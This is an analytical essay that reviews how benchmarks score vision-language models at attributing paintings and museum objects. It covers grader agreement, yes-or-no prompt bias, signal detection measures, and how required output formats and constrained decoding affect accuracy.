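Scores also depend on how each museum catalogues anonymous works. All the blank fields come from the Metropolitan Museum, and 200 of the 201 makers listed as unknown come from the Getty. A model that writes "possibly a Delft workshop" about an anonymous jug therefore earns a point if the jug is at the Metropolitan, but probably not if it is at the Getty. Because the prompt encouraged tentative answers, this may partly explain why both models did so much better on blanks than on makers listed as unknown.

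One result about creators does not fully support the conclusion drawn from it. Of the 2,385 creator answers that the grader accepted, 83.5% came with a mistake in another field, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that knowing the maker does not mean knowing the other facts. In one good example, Qwen3-VL-Flash correctly named the Union Porcelain Works, an American company, as the maker of a compote but called the object European. But many of the accepted answers named no maker. For GPT-4.1-mini, about three quarters of the accepted answers were for objects with no named maker. A wrong date alongside the answer "unknown" is not evidence that the model failed to connect two things it knows.

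One alternative is to leave out anonymous works, as Balauca, Garai and colleagues (2024) did in *Understanding Museum Exhibits using Vision-Language Reasoning* when they turned museum records into 200 million questions and answers, some about an object's creator. This removes the reward for always answering "unknown", but the test then can't be used to detect whether a model invents a maker for an anonymous jug. Including anonymous works and reporting their scores separately avoids both problems.

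Balauca and colleagues' scoring would also misjudge some answers that name painters. They count an answer as completely precise if all its words are in the reference, and as partially precise if only some are. If the reference is "Claude Monet", the answer "Claude" is completely precise, but "The painter is Claude Monet" is only partially precise, as is "Claude Lorrain", a different painter.

### How far to trust the ranking

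Jiang and colleagues also compared the grader with people on complete records, meaning replies with all five fields right. In the 584 replies where people had labelled every field, the human labels gave 25 complete records and the grader gave 27. Although the totals were close, the two rankings of the nine models had a correlation of only 0.283, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. GPT-4.1-mini ranked first under the human labels, and Pixtral-12B ranked first under the grader.

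This is less damning than it sounds, because the counts are so small. GPT-4.1-mini got 4 complete records out of 51 according to the human labels and 2 according to the grader. For Pixtral-12B, the counts were 4 and 5 out of 67. Two or three replies can change the ranking, so it would be unreliable whoever did the scoring, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0 to 0.91. For the share of individual fields that were right, which is based on many more decisions, the correlation was 0.650, and Qwen3-VL-Flash came first in both rankings.

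The 0.283 figure is a good reason not to rank these models by complete records from this sample, but it is poor evidence on whether a model can grade creators' names. A complete record also requires a matching title, and the human annotators disagreed most about titles.

A better reason for caution is that the grader's decisions varied between runs. Jiang and colleagues ran it once to compare the candidate graders and again on the full benchmark, with the same rules but stricter requirements for the output format. Of the 3,187 human-labelled decisions, 145 changed in the second run. Fifty of those changes brought the grader into agreement with the human label and 95 took it out of agreement, so kappa fell from 0.787 to 0.759. Some decline was to be expected, since 0.787 was the highest of the four candidates' scores on the same labels used to choose among them.

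Some of the published cases contain clear grading mistakes. The museum gives no place of origin for the andirons, so GPT-4.1-mini's definite answer, "United States", should have scored 0. The grader gave it 1, despite noting the mismatch in its written reason. The grader also accepted the definite answer "Jingdezhen" for a Chinese basin with no recorded origin, because GPT-5.4-mini had expressed doubt in the separate field for the creator.

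Both mistakes involve blank references, which a program can detect on its own. The program could send those fields to a grader, ask only whether the answer is tentative, and keep name matching separate. Asking for reasons was useful in any case, because only the reasons showed why the grader accepted the basin's origin.

### Tests with paintings alone

A side test in *ArtSeek* used the question closest to "Who painted this?" Fanelli and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL-32B 326 paintings to find out which ones it already recognised, and asked, "What painting is this, and who painted it?" The model had to fill in the title and artist fields, and write UNKNOWN in any it could not fill.

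The model named the right artist for 122 paintings (37.4%) and the right title for 73 (22.4%). It got both right for 49. For another 73, it got the artist right but not the title. This suggests it sometimes recognised a painter's style rather than the particular painting, though it may also have recognised the painting and given a title the grader did not accept.

The model grader had instructions to accept variant and transliterated names, to reject a school or workshop if the true artist was a named individual, and to count UNKNOWN as wrong. These rules are sensible for paintings with a known painter, and stricter about workshops than a general instruction to accept equivalent answers. The published counts combine UNKNOWN with wrong names, although a program could have separated them by searching for that one word. Three people checked the study's main grader, Microsoft's phi-4, on descriptions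 of paintings but not on painters' names.

Fanelli and colleagues also used ArtQuest, an existing set of questions that includes one about the artist. They scored the artist answers by searching each reply for the reference answer, not by using a grader's verdict. Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 13.5%, and their full system, which adds a trained classifier and passages from Wikipedia, scored 14.6%. An older model trained on 115,000 ArtQuest questions had scored 34.1% under exact match. Such training teaches a model the dataset's format for names as well as who painted what, so the comparison makes the older model look better at identifying artists than it is.

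The same Qwen model named the artist for 37.4% of one set of paintings and 13.5% of another. ArtQuest's paintings may well be more obscure, but the scoring also differed, and a search for a full name rejects a bare surname. Scoring made a large difference on another ArtQuest question, which asked for a painting's period. The reference was a range such as 1601–1650, while the model wrote "the early seventeenth century". The string search scored the replies at 0.0%, and a model grader scored the same replies at 54.0%. Fanelli and colleagues also ran that grader on the artist replies but published no separate figure for them, so it is unclear how much of the gap between 37.4% and 13.5% comes from scoring.

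Scoring is unlikely to explain all of the low accuracy, because naming a painter from the picture alone is hard. Fanelli and colleagues' own classifier, trained on WikiArt, picked the right artist from 2,501 for 29.6% of the paintings it had not seen. Because it chose from a fixed list, spelling could not have affected its score.

None of these tests asked the strongest current models to name a painter. The nine models in *Pothen* are mostly small or inexpensive versions, and Qwen2.5-VL-32B dates from 2025. The nearest evidence for larger models comes from *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026), which gave twelve models 871 art-history questions written by teachers and examiners. Claude Opus 4.6 scored above 94% on multiple choice but 23.9% on the 75 questions that required it to fill a gap in its own words. The two scores cover different questions, since those 75 all come from Italian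 school exercises on Renaissance painting, while the multiple-choice questions include American examinations. The gaps are also not specifically for painters' names, and more than one word can often fill a gap correctly. Some of the 70-point difference may therefore come from correct answers marked wrong because they didn't match the expected word, and someone would have to read the rejected answers to find out how many.

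## What does a yes-or-no question about the painter measure?

Fu and colleagues avoided free-text names by putting a painter's name in the question, so that a model only had to answer yes or no. The answers depend both on whether the model can tell the right painter from a wrong one and on how readily it says yes to any name. Their design largely separates the two, but it doesn't show whom the model would have named.

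### Two prompts, four sets of pictures

Fu and colleagues made three imitations of each of the 39,530 WikiArt paintings, which cover 27 styles. GPT-4.1-mini wrote a caption for each painting. Three image generators (Stable Diffusion, Flux and F-Lite) then received the caption, the painter's name and an instruction to produce something close to the painter's work but not a copy.

Six models answered questions about all four sets: GPT-4.1-mini, Google's Gemma3-12B, Meta's Llama 3.2-11B, Microsoft's Phi-4, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Mistral's Pixtral-12B. Current models perform much better than all six, so the method now matters more than the scores.

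Each model saw every picture twice. The first prompt asked whether the picture was "a real painting from" the right painter, and ended "Please answer only yes or no". The second named a wrong painter instead, picked at random from the other 127. Without the second prompt, a model that always said yes would have scored 100% on the real paintings. For an imitation, the "right" painter is the one the generator imitated, and the correct answer to both prompts is no.

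### What the average measures

Fu and colleagues rescale the accuracy on each prompt so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect record scores 1:

C = (percentage correct − 50) / 50

C1 is the score on the first prompt and C2 the score on the second. Their combined score is the mean of the two.

For real paintings, this mean has a simple meaning. Let H be the share of paintings for which the model says yes to the right painter, and F the share for which it says yes to a wrong one. Yes is correct on the first prompt, so C1 = (100H − 50) / 50 = 2H − 1. No is correct on the second, so the share of correct answers is 1 − F, and C2 = 1 − 2F. Then:

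(C1 + C2) / 2 = (2H − 1 + 1 − 2F) / 2 = H − F

The mean therefore measures how much more often the model answers yes for the right painter than for a wrong one. The table shows this mean for five invented models.

| Behaviour | H | F | C1 | C2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says yes | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always says no | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Says yes to 90% of prompts at random | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | −0.8 | 0 |
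| Right on 70% of each prompt | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because every painting gets both prompts, H − F also equals the share of paintings with two right answers minus the share with two wrong ones. A model with a mean of 0.4 must have answered both prompts correctly for at least 40% of the paintings. The exact share would be worth publishing too. *System-Mediated Attention Imbalances Make Vision-Language Models Say Yes* (Chan, Suresh and colleagues, 2026) reports it as "paired accuracy" for other tasks. On Winoground, a test of captions that differ only in word order, the older model LLaVA-1.5 7B answered 53.4% of the prompts correctly but got both prompts right in only 7.4% of the pairs.

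### One model says no, another says yes

Response bias is a tendency to give the same answer whatever the picture shows, and two of the six models had a strong one. GPT-4.1-mini mostly answered no, whether the question named the right painter or the wrong one, and Pixtral mostly answered yes to both. Judged only on the first prompt, which named the right painter, Pixtral would have seemed good at recognizing painters and GPT-4.1-mini very bad at it.

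Gemma3-12B and Llama 3.2-11B had the highest means. Each scored above 0.4 on both prompts, so it was right more than 70% of the time on each. Fu and colleagues conclude that none of the models is a reliable source on who painted a picture, which seems fair for these six.

H − F removes the reward for bias, but it can still make a biased model look less able than it is. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyse yes-or-no decisions, has a pair of measures for this:

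d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

Here z converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The value d′ measures the ability to tell the two cases apart, and c measures bias, which is positive towards no and negative towards yes.

*Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) applies these measures to a task with videos, some of which lack the moment of contact. Gemini 2.5 Pro said yes to 83% of the complete videos and 67% of the incomplete ones, and Qwen2.5-72B said yes to 57% and 37%. Both models have a d′ of 0.51, but c is −0.70 for Gemini and +0.08 for Qwen. H − F is 0.16 for Gemini and 0.20 for Qwen, so Qwen ranks higher on that measure even though the two models were equally good at telling the videos apart.

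The effect grows with the bias. A model with H = 0.70 and F = 0.30 has a d′ of 1.05 and a mean of 0.40. If a stronger bias toward no made it say yes to only 1% of wrong painters, the same d′ would give it an H of about 0.10 and a mean of 0.09. GPT-4.1-mini may therefore contain more information about painters than can be seen from its yes-or-no answers. It named some makers correctly when Jiang and colleagues asked it open-ended questions about museum objects.

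When a model always gives the same answer, researchers can still compare the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Walter and colleagues, 2026) uses the difference Δ = log p(yes) − log p(no). If Δ is usually higher for the right painter than for a wrong one, the model can tell them apart even if it says no to both. This measure would be easy to add for the five models with public weights in Fu and colleagues' study.

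### Which way models lean

Research on vision-language models has mostly found that they tend to answer yes. In Chan and colleagues' tests, LLaVA-1.5 7B answered yes to 95.4% of the Winoground prompts, although yes was correct for only half of them. *VaPR* (2025) reports the same tendency in fine-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL.

Text-only models, by contrast, often lean towards "no". *RBCorr* (2026) found a moderate preference for "no" in every model it covered, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) also found a lean towards "no". According to *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), the direction depends on the model, and some current reasoning models still have an extreme preference for one answer.

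The same model's bias can also vary with the type of question. LLaVA-1.5 7B, which was strongly biased toward yes on Winoground, answered yes to only 42.3% of prompts on MME, where half the correct answers are yes and many questions are about whether a picture shows a certain landmark, film or type of artwork. A bias measured on photographs of kitchens therefore can't be used to correct answers about paintings.

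The best recent evidence comes from *MissingBench-Verified* (Luo, Guo and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models released in 2026. The researchers removed one essential part from an object in a photograph, such as the handlebar of a bicycle, and asked the models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. The models were right 94–100% of the time on the original photographs. On the edited ones, they still called the missing part visible in 30–60% of cases, while human annotators almost never did.

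If both "visible" options count as yes, GPT-6.1 Sol had an H of 0.998 and an F of 0.531, which gives a mean of 0.47 on Fu and colleagues' scale. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored highest, at 0.67. A bias toward the word "yes" can't explain these errors, because the answer options didn't include it. Five of the models also answered an open version of the question that didn't name the part, and they ranked in the same order. The models probably report a handlebar because bicycles usually have one.

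Lan and colleagues found a similar effect with an actual yes-or-no question. They replaced an object in a photograph with an unrelated one and asked whether the original object was there. Gemma-3-12B, one of the models in the painting study, answered yes half the time, and three Qwen3-VL models answered yes 27–35% of the time. Offering "unknown" as a third answer hardly helped. With no image, six of the seven models never gave that answer.

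A "yes" is also ambiguous because it combines a verdict, a word and a position in the prompt, as *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) points out. Fu and colleagues always wrote "yes or no" in that order, so Pixtral may have favoured agreement, the word "yes" or simply the first option. Other models differ in which bias they show. In true-or-false tests for *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026), LLaVA-1.5-7B preferred the word "true" wherever it stood, while LLaVA-NeXT-7B preferred whichever option came first. Writing "no or yes" in half the prompts would show which kind of bias a model has.

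### A random painter is an easy contrast

The second prompt detects a model that agrees with everything, but its question is rarely hard. For Monet's *La Grenouillère*, the wrong painter might be Andy Warhol, Hans Memling or Katsushika Hokusai. Renoir would make the question hard, but his name comes up once in 127 draws.

Suppose a model recognises only broad schools of painting, and every painter on the list shares a school with nine others. The model answers yes whenever the named painter's school fits the picture. Then H = 1, F = 9/127 = 0.07 and the mean is 0.93, although the model can't distinguish between painters of the same school.

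The POPE object test shows how much the choice of wrong answer can matter. It asks whether an object is in a photograph, and picks the absent objects either at random or because they tend to occur in such scenes. In Chan and colleagues' results, LLaVA-1.5 7B was right 90.4% of the time with random objects and 82.2% with related ones. These figures and its overall rate of yes answers imply that it confirmed present objects at the same rate in both cases (H = 0.90), but was nearly three times as likely to accept an absent object when it was related to the scene (F = 0.26, up from 0.09).

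The test was fairly easy, which makes the weak results in the painting study more convincing and the strong ones harder to interpret. Utagawa Kuniyoshi, who designed Japanese woodblock prints, had the best average score, above 0.8. Hokusai is the only other Japanese artist on the list, so a model could do well on Kuniyoshi just by recognising a Japanese print. But Hokusai had the same advantage and came only 23rd, so it can't be the whole explanation. Fu and colleagues suggest asking about painters with similar styles in future work.

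Even with the second prompt, the score for an individual painter can also reflect how a model responds to the name rather than to the pictures. A model that says yes whenever the prompt contains "Kuniyoshi" and no to every other name gets H = 1 and F = 0 on Kuniyoshi's pictures, a perfect score, without using the images. This adds almost nothing to the model's average over all 128 painters, so it barely affects the comparison of models, but it can distort the ranking of painters. The remedy is to calculate F from the pictures by other people for which the program offered Kuniyoshi as the wrong painter. There should be about 300 such pictures for each name, and the raw answers are public.

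### What does "real painting" mean?

The word "real" adds a question about authenticity to the one about authorship. The table shows how this affects how to interpret a wrong answer, setting aside any response bias.

| Picture | Painter named | Correct answer | What a wrong answer may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monet's own | Monet | yes | The model sees another painter's hand, or takes the picture for a copy |
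| Monet's own | Renoir | no | The model confuses Monet with Renoir |
| Imitation of Monet | Monet | no | The model takes the imitation for an original, or judges only the style |
| Imitation of Monet | Renoir | no | The model confuses the styles and misses the imitation |

On the imitations, the combined score also no longer corrects for bias. If a is the share of yes answers for the imitated painter and b the share for a random one, then C1 = 1 − 2a and C2 = 1 − 2b. Their mean is 1 − a − b, so a model that always says no gets a perfect score of 1.

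GPT-4.1-mini came first on the Stable Diffusion images, rejecting the suggested painter for more than 95% of them. But it also rejects most correct attributions, so this result is no evidence that it can spot a fake. Fu and colleagues note that the result is consistent with the model's behaviour on real paintings, but they still conclude that it "excels at rejecting attribution". Pixtral, which tends to agree with the suggested attribution, came last.

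A fairer test of detection takes the rate of yes answers to a name on real pictures and subtracts the rate for the same name on imitations (H − a). By this measure, Llama 3.2-11B did well against Flux and F-Lite. It accepted more than 70% of the right names on real paintings and almost none on those generators' images. But it may have rejected the images only because they didn't look much like Van Goghs. Stable Diffusion mostly imitated Van Gogh's style better than the other two generators, according to Fu and colleagues, and the models misattributed its images more often.

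Models also accepted the imitated painter more often than a random one. They were responding to style, as one would hope in a test of authorship, but because the question included the word "real", accepting the imitated painter was a mistake.

The results for famous painters make sense if the models are reluctant to call those painters' work real. Of the ten painters with the best scores on Stable Diffusion images, eight were in the bottom half for real paintings, including Leonardo da Vinci, Michelangelo, Salvador Dalí and M.C. Escher. Escher came last of all 128 on real pictures, with a mean close to 0, and first on the Stable Diffusion ones. A model that answers no to almost any picture offered as a real Escher would produce both results, whether or not it can recognise his style. Fu and colleagues suggest instead that the models recognise his style in neither set.

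The word "painting" may have contributed, since Escher was mainly a printmaker and a model that took the word literally could answer no because his lithographs aren't paintings. The success with Kuniyoshi counts against this, because his prints aren't paintings either.

### No to the Mona Lisa

None of the six models accepted the *Mona Lisa* as a real Leonardo, nor *The Kiss* as a real Klimt. Fu and colleagues describe this as a failure to recognise "arguably the most famous painting in the world". IPTC's *Can AI Recognize Art?* (2026), a summary from the Madrid research centre behind the study, says more mildly that such masterpieces "were not consistently recognized".

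A "no" doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the picture. The model is given a digital file, and the *Mona Lisa* exists in many copies, posters and parodies, so a model could identify the picture correctly and still answer that this version isn't real. Fu and colleagues suggest studying whether a painter's presence on mugs, T-shirts and cheap reproductions affects the results.

The six answers are also not equally informative. GPT-4.1-mini answers "no" to nearly everything, so its "no" to Leonardo adds little. Pixtral's "no" is more informative because it answers "yes" to most correct painters, and "yes" would have been the likelier answer if it had not recognised the *Mona Lisa*. Its "no" could be a chance error on one picture, but it could equally be that Pixtral recognised the painting and classified the file as a reproduction.

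A little evidence suggests that small models know such pictures. In one example from *LightDecision-1* (2026), models with 4 and 27 billion parameters had to choose a painting's title from a list of ten. Both gave the correct title, Velázquez's *Las Meninas*, more than 99% of the probability. This is a single published example, and the other titles, such as *The Starry Night* and *The Last Supper*, were easy to rule out.

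To find out what happened with the *Mona Lisa*, a researcher could ask the same six models "What is this painting called?" and "Who painted the original of this picture?" A model that answers "Leonardo da Vinci" to the second question but "no" to the yes-or-no question has recognised the picture and doubted its authenticity. An answer of "Raphael" or "I don't know" is much better evidence of a failure to recognise the picture than a "no" to the yes-or-no question.

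### Confirming a name and producing one

A "no" never reveals which painter the model has in mind, and this larger gap would remain even if the wrong painter were well chosen. *Speaking images* (2025) describes a Llama model that was shown *Azzurri*, a 1909 painting by the Italian Ettore Tito, and suggested John Singer Sargent, an American working in the same period. That answer is wrong but reflects some understanding of the picture. If asked whether Tito painted it, the model might have said no, and that answer would have counted the same as a "no" from a model that thought the picture was by Rubens.

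A correct "yes" is also weaker evidence than a correct name, because naming is often the hard part. In *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, Min, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four recent models questions that require facts about whatever a picture shows, such as when a tower was built. In 76.3% of the wrong replies, the model had misidentified the subject of the picture. When the researchers replaced the picture with the subject's name, the models answered 84.9% of those questions correctly, so they usually knew the facts but couldn't identify the subject from the picture. A question that mentions Monet doesn't test that step, because it supplies the name.

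Min and colleagues didn't ask models to confirm names, so this is indirect evidence about yes-or-no questions. In a second experiment, they took questions that a model answered correctly only some of the time and inserted a distinctive detail into its reasoning just before its first wrong guess. Such a detail might be the keys that identify one of two old men in a painting as Saint Peter. This raised the rate of correct names by 13.3 percentage points, while inserting a general description of the picture raised it by 2.1. A painter's name in the question may help in a similar way, for example if "Klimt" prompts the model to look for gold leaf.

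Lan and colleagues compared yes-or-no and open questions more directly, though they asked about objects rather than painters. When asked whether an object was in one of POPE's photographs, the models said yes for 93–99% of the objects that were present. When asked openly which objects were there, they typically ranked the target object's name only 85th among the possible next tokens. These figures exaggerate the gap, because a photograph contains many objects and a reply may well begin with "The". A painting usually has one painter, so it would allow a cleaner comparison.

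The yes-or-no question is still the right one for some purposes. Scoring it takes a line of code, and the second prompt reveals a bias that a single accuracy figure would hide. People also ask chatbots questions in this form. Pixtral's tendency to answer yes would mislead someone who asks "Is this a Rembrandt?" when it isn't, and a test that asks "Who painted this?" might never reveal that tendency.

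Fu and colleagues don't claim that their prompts cover more than this, and they propose open questions as further work. Because they published the raw answers, a researcher could ask the same models the open question about the same paintings and see how often a model that says yes to Monet also names him.

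## Does a required output format make models less accurate?

A required format can lower a model's accuracy, mainly when the model has to reason inside the format. There is less evidence on short factual answers, and it mostly suggests that the format does little harm. But software that blocks the way a model would naturally write a name can turn a right answer into a wrong one.

### Asking and enforcing

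Researchers can request an "artist" field in the prompt, but the model may leave it out. Constrained decoding forces the model to include it. If a study introduces the prompt instruction and constrained decoding together, researchers can't tell which one changed the scores.

A language model writes by giving every token in its vocabulary a probability and picking one, over and over. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) describes how enforcement changes this. Before each pick, a parser takes the text so far and the rules of the format, and returns the tokens that may come next. The software removes all the others, which researchers call masking, and rescales the rest so that they add up to 1:

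P_C(s_t | s_<t) = P(s_t | s_<t) × 1[format permits s_t] / Z_t

Here s_t is the next token and s_<t is everything before it, including the prompt. The bracket equals 1 if the format permits the token and 0 if it doesn't. Z_t is the total probability the model gave to the permitted tokens.

If a reply would have followed the format anyway, the mask never removes a token the model would have picked, so the reply stays the same. The mask can therefore change accuracy by at most the share of unmasked replies that break the format, however the researcher defines accuracy. If 3 replies in 100 break it, the score can move by at most 3 points. Counting the broken replies is a useful check before switching the mask on.

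Because the mask works one token at a time, it can also distort the probabilities of whole answers. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) gives an example with strings of five binary digits, all equally likely. The format permits every string that starts with 1, but only 00000 among those that start with 0. That leaves 17 valid strings, each of which should have a probability of 1/17. Under the mask, the model still starts with 0 half the time and then has to write four more zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2. Similarly, if a list of permitted names includes Paul Cézanne but no other Paul, a model that starts to write "Paul Klee" has to finish with Cézanne.

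### The warning from 2024

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) set off much of the debate. It compared free text with JSON and two similar formats on reasoning and classification tasks, mainly using five models that are now long outdated. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics questions, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.6% in free text and 49.3% when prompted for JSON with specified fields. Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions weaken reasoning, and that stricter ones generally weaken it more.

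Some of their losses have simpler causes. Claude 3 Haiku fell from 86.5% to 23.4% on the same questions, but the parser could not read 60% of its JSON replies, which probably accounts for most of the drop. On another task, which asked for the last letters of several names joined together, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 56.7% in free text but 1.8% in JSON mode, a provider's setting for producing valid JSON. In every JSON-mode reply it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so it answered before reasoning.

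Tam and colleagues also scored free-text GSM8K replies twice, once with a regular expression and once with Claude 3 Haiku as the parser.

| Model | Regular expression | Model as parser | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 25.8% | 69.3% | 43.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4% | 52.4% | 42.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 43.7% | 75.5% | 31.8 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.4% | 85.8% | 18.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.9% | 55.7% | 8.8 |
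| Gemma 2 9B | 82.5% | 86.0% | 3.5 |

The pattern required digits directly after "The final answer is", so it failed when a dollar sign came before the number. Llama 3 8B ranks above GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini when the pattern is used to extract answers, but below both when the model parser is used. Anyone who scored free-text answers with this pattern and JSON answers by reading a field would have concluded that JSON makes Gemini much better at arithmetic.

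Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the original comparison was unequal. One JSON-mode prompt included the instruction "You must use the tool" but didn't mention JSON or name the fields. Kurt rewrote the prompt and ran the last-letter task again on Llama 3 8B, which scored 73% when asked for JSON and 77% when the software enforced it. The original study found less than 10% in JSON mode. Kurt also rescored one batch of the study's recorded free-text replies. A strict pattern gave 35%, Claude gave 57%, and a longer list of patterns gave 61%, because it could match answers such as "e-S-S-E". He wrote the extra patterns after looking at what the strict one had missed, so 61% probably overstates how well they work in general.

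Kurt is right about the prompts. But his company, .txt, sells structured generation, and his own test wasn't neutral either, because the enforced version allowed only answers of four capital letters. That gave the model information about the answer as well as its format.

### Most of the loss comes with the request

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by running the same prompts with and without a mask. They tested ten models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The table shows the average change in accuracy from free text across the three tasks. For Claude and Grok, enforcement was available only for JSON.

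| Model | Free text | Format requested (points) | Format also enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7% | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9% | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2% | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
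| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 |

Averaged over the six open-weight models (the first six rows), accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% with a format request, and 55.7% with both the request and a mask. The request lowered accuracy by 4.2 points and the mask by another 1.6. Of 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect, and 36 of those already showed it with the request alone. Lee and colleagues conclude that the loss comes mainly from the prompt. That seems right, though the mask accounts for more than a quarter of the average loss.

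Some of the accuracy lost when software enforces a format may be due to the particular grammar used. The XML grammar bans the characters < and > inside the reasoning, so a model cannot write "x > 0" while it works. On the mathematics questions, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 4.1 points lower when prompted to use XML and 12.0 points lower when the software enforced it.

The three newer closed models lost no accuracy on average when the prompt only asked for a format. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy fell sharply when the format was enforced, but only in formats other than JSON. With an XML mask it lost 59.4 points on mathematics, because it filled the answer field with phrases such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars. They acknowledge that four closed models from three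 companies are too few to show that the problem has gone away, but the results show that a model can follow a required format without losing accuracy.

They also found a scoring error that would have exaggerated the loss in accuracy. Their program kept missing correct mathematical answers inside the markup, so they switched to a model grader. Molfese and colleagues had similarly found that whether reasoning seemed to help depended on the method used to extract answers.

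Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found the opposite split between request and mask, using three open models and 200 GSM8K questions.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Two of the models did better when asked for JSON, and all three did worse under the mask. Llama's score fell by 25.3 points under the mask, so at least a quarter of the replies it wrote on request must have broken the grammar, assuming the software worked properly. In another of Verma's tests, models had to choose a software function and fill in its arguments. The same Llama model wrote valid calls every time without a mask, and adding one did not change its accuracy. The effect of a mask seems to depend on how much a model's usual output differs from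 the required format, which would also explain why the two studies disagree.

Token limits can distort such comparisons. In Verma's first run, Qwen3-8B scored only 27.2% in free text because the limit cut off its long deliberations before it reached an answer. The low score would have looked like a large effect of the format.

### Reasoning first, formatting second

*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) argues that a required format lowers accuracy when a model has to write in it before it has finished reasoning. Fan tested four models on the hardest level of a competition mathematics set. The JSON prompt was 1,774 characters long and asked for the known values, the approach, each step with a check, and the final answer. With it, Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy fell from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's hardly changed. Haiku scored 80.7% when a prompt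 asked for the same content in prose, so the extra instructions explain only a small part of its loss.

The token limit and the size of the schema may explain why Haiku 4.5 lost accuracy here but lost nothing on competition mathematics in Lee and colleagues' tests. About half of Haiku's replies under the long schema reached Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens, and its accuracy rose to 84.0% with a limit of 8,192. With a short schema that had a single field for reasoning, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% in free text in the same batch. GPT-4o-mini never reached the token limit, so cut-off replies can't explain its loss under the long schema, but it lost less than a point with the short schema.

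A schema can also be too short. When Fan asked for JSON containing only the answer, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0% because it no longer wrote out any working. A record about a painting can avoid both problems with a field for observations followed by one for the artist.

The results for the strongest models are less certain. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on another mathematics competition. Fan cites this as evidence that even leading models lose accuracy, but the difference is 7 problems in 133 and isn't statistically significant (p = 0.09). When Fan later repeated the long-schema test on Sonnet, the model scored 60% and 63% instead of 93%. Fan attributes this to a change on the provider's side and keeps the earlier figure, but the lower scores weaken the claim that Sonnet can handle the long schema without losing accuracy.

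The evidence for the remedy, separating the reasoning from the formatting, is stronger than the evidence for the explanation. Fan had models reason freely and then convert their solution to JSON, which recovered about 80% of Haiku's loss in accuracy and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's. Lee and colleagues used two separate calls and mentioned the format only in the second. This improved accuracy significantly in 42 of their 72 combinations and lowered it in 2. Letting the model reason in a hidden scratchpad before a formatted reply improved accuracy in 43 combinations but lowered it in 11.

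A model can also reason and format its answer in a single reply. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) let the model write freely until it produces a trigger token, then switch on the mask. Asking for a last line that begins with "Final answer:" applies the same idea without a mask.

### A proof that a mask cannot lower accuracy

In October 2026, most of the same team published a proof that seems to settle the question of enforcement (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026). *Constrained Decoding* considers a model that has finished its reasoning and is about to write its answer. Only the mask changes, while the prompt, the expected format and the reasoning stay the same.

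Let Y* be the reference answer, a sequence of T tokens, and suppose that the format permits it. Its probability under the mask is the product of the masked probabilities of its tokens:

P_C(Y*) = P(Y*) / (Z_1 × Z_2 × … × Z_T) ≥ P(Y*)

Each Z is a share of the model's probability, so it lies between 0 and 1, and dividing by it cannot make P(Y*) smaller. If the mask removes any token that the model might have picked on the way to Y*, the probability rises. The result also holds for a model that always picks the most likely token, because removing other tokens cannot lower the rank of the tokens in the reference answer.

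The proof defines a correct answer as one that equals Y*, a single string. A right answer in any other form counts as wrong, with or without the mask. Nguyen and colleagues apply this strictly, and count even valid JSON as a failure if the model wraps it in code-block markers. This helps to explain some of their largest gains. Gemma 2 9B scored 0% on GSM8K when asked for JSON without a mask, because the parser could read almost none of its replies. With a mask, it scored 86.7%. It also scored 82.9% without a mask when it could reason freely and add a short piece of JSON at the end, so it could evidently already do the arithmetic.

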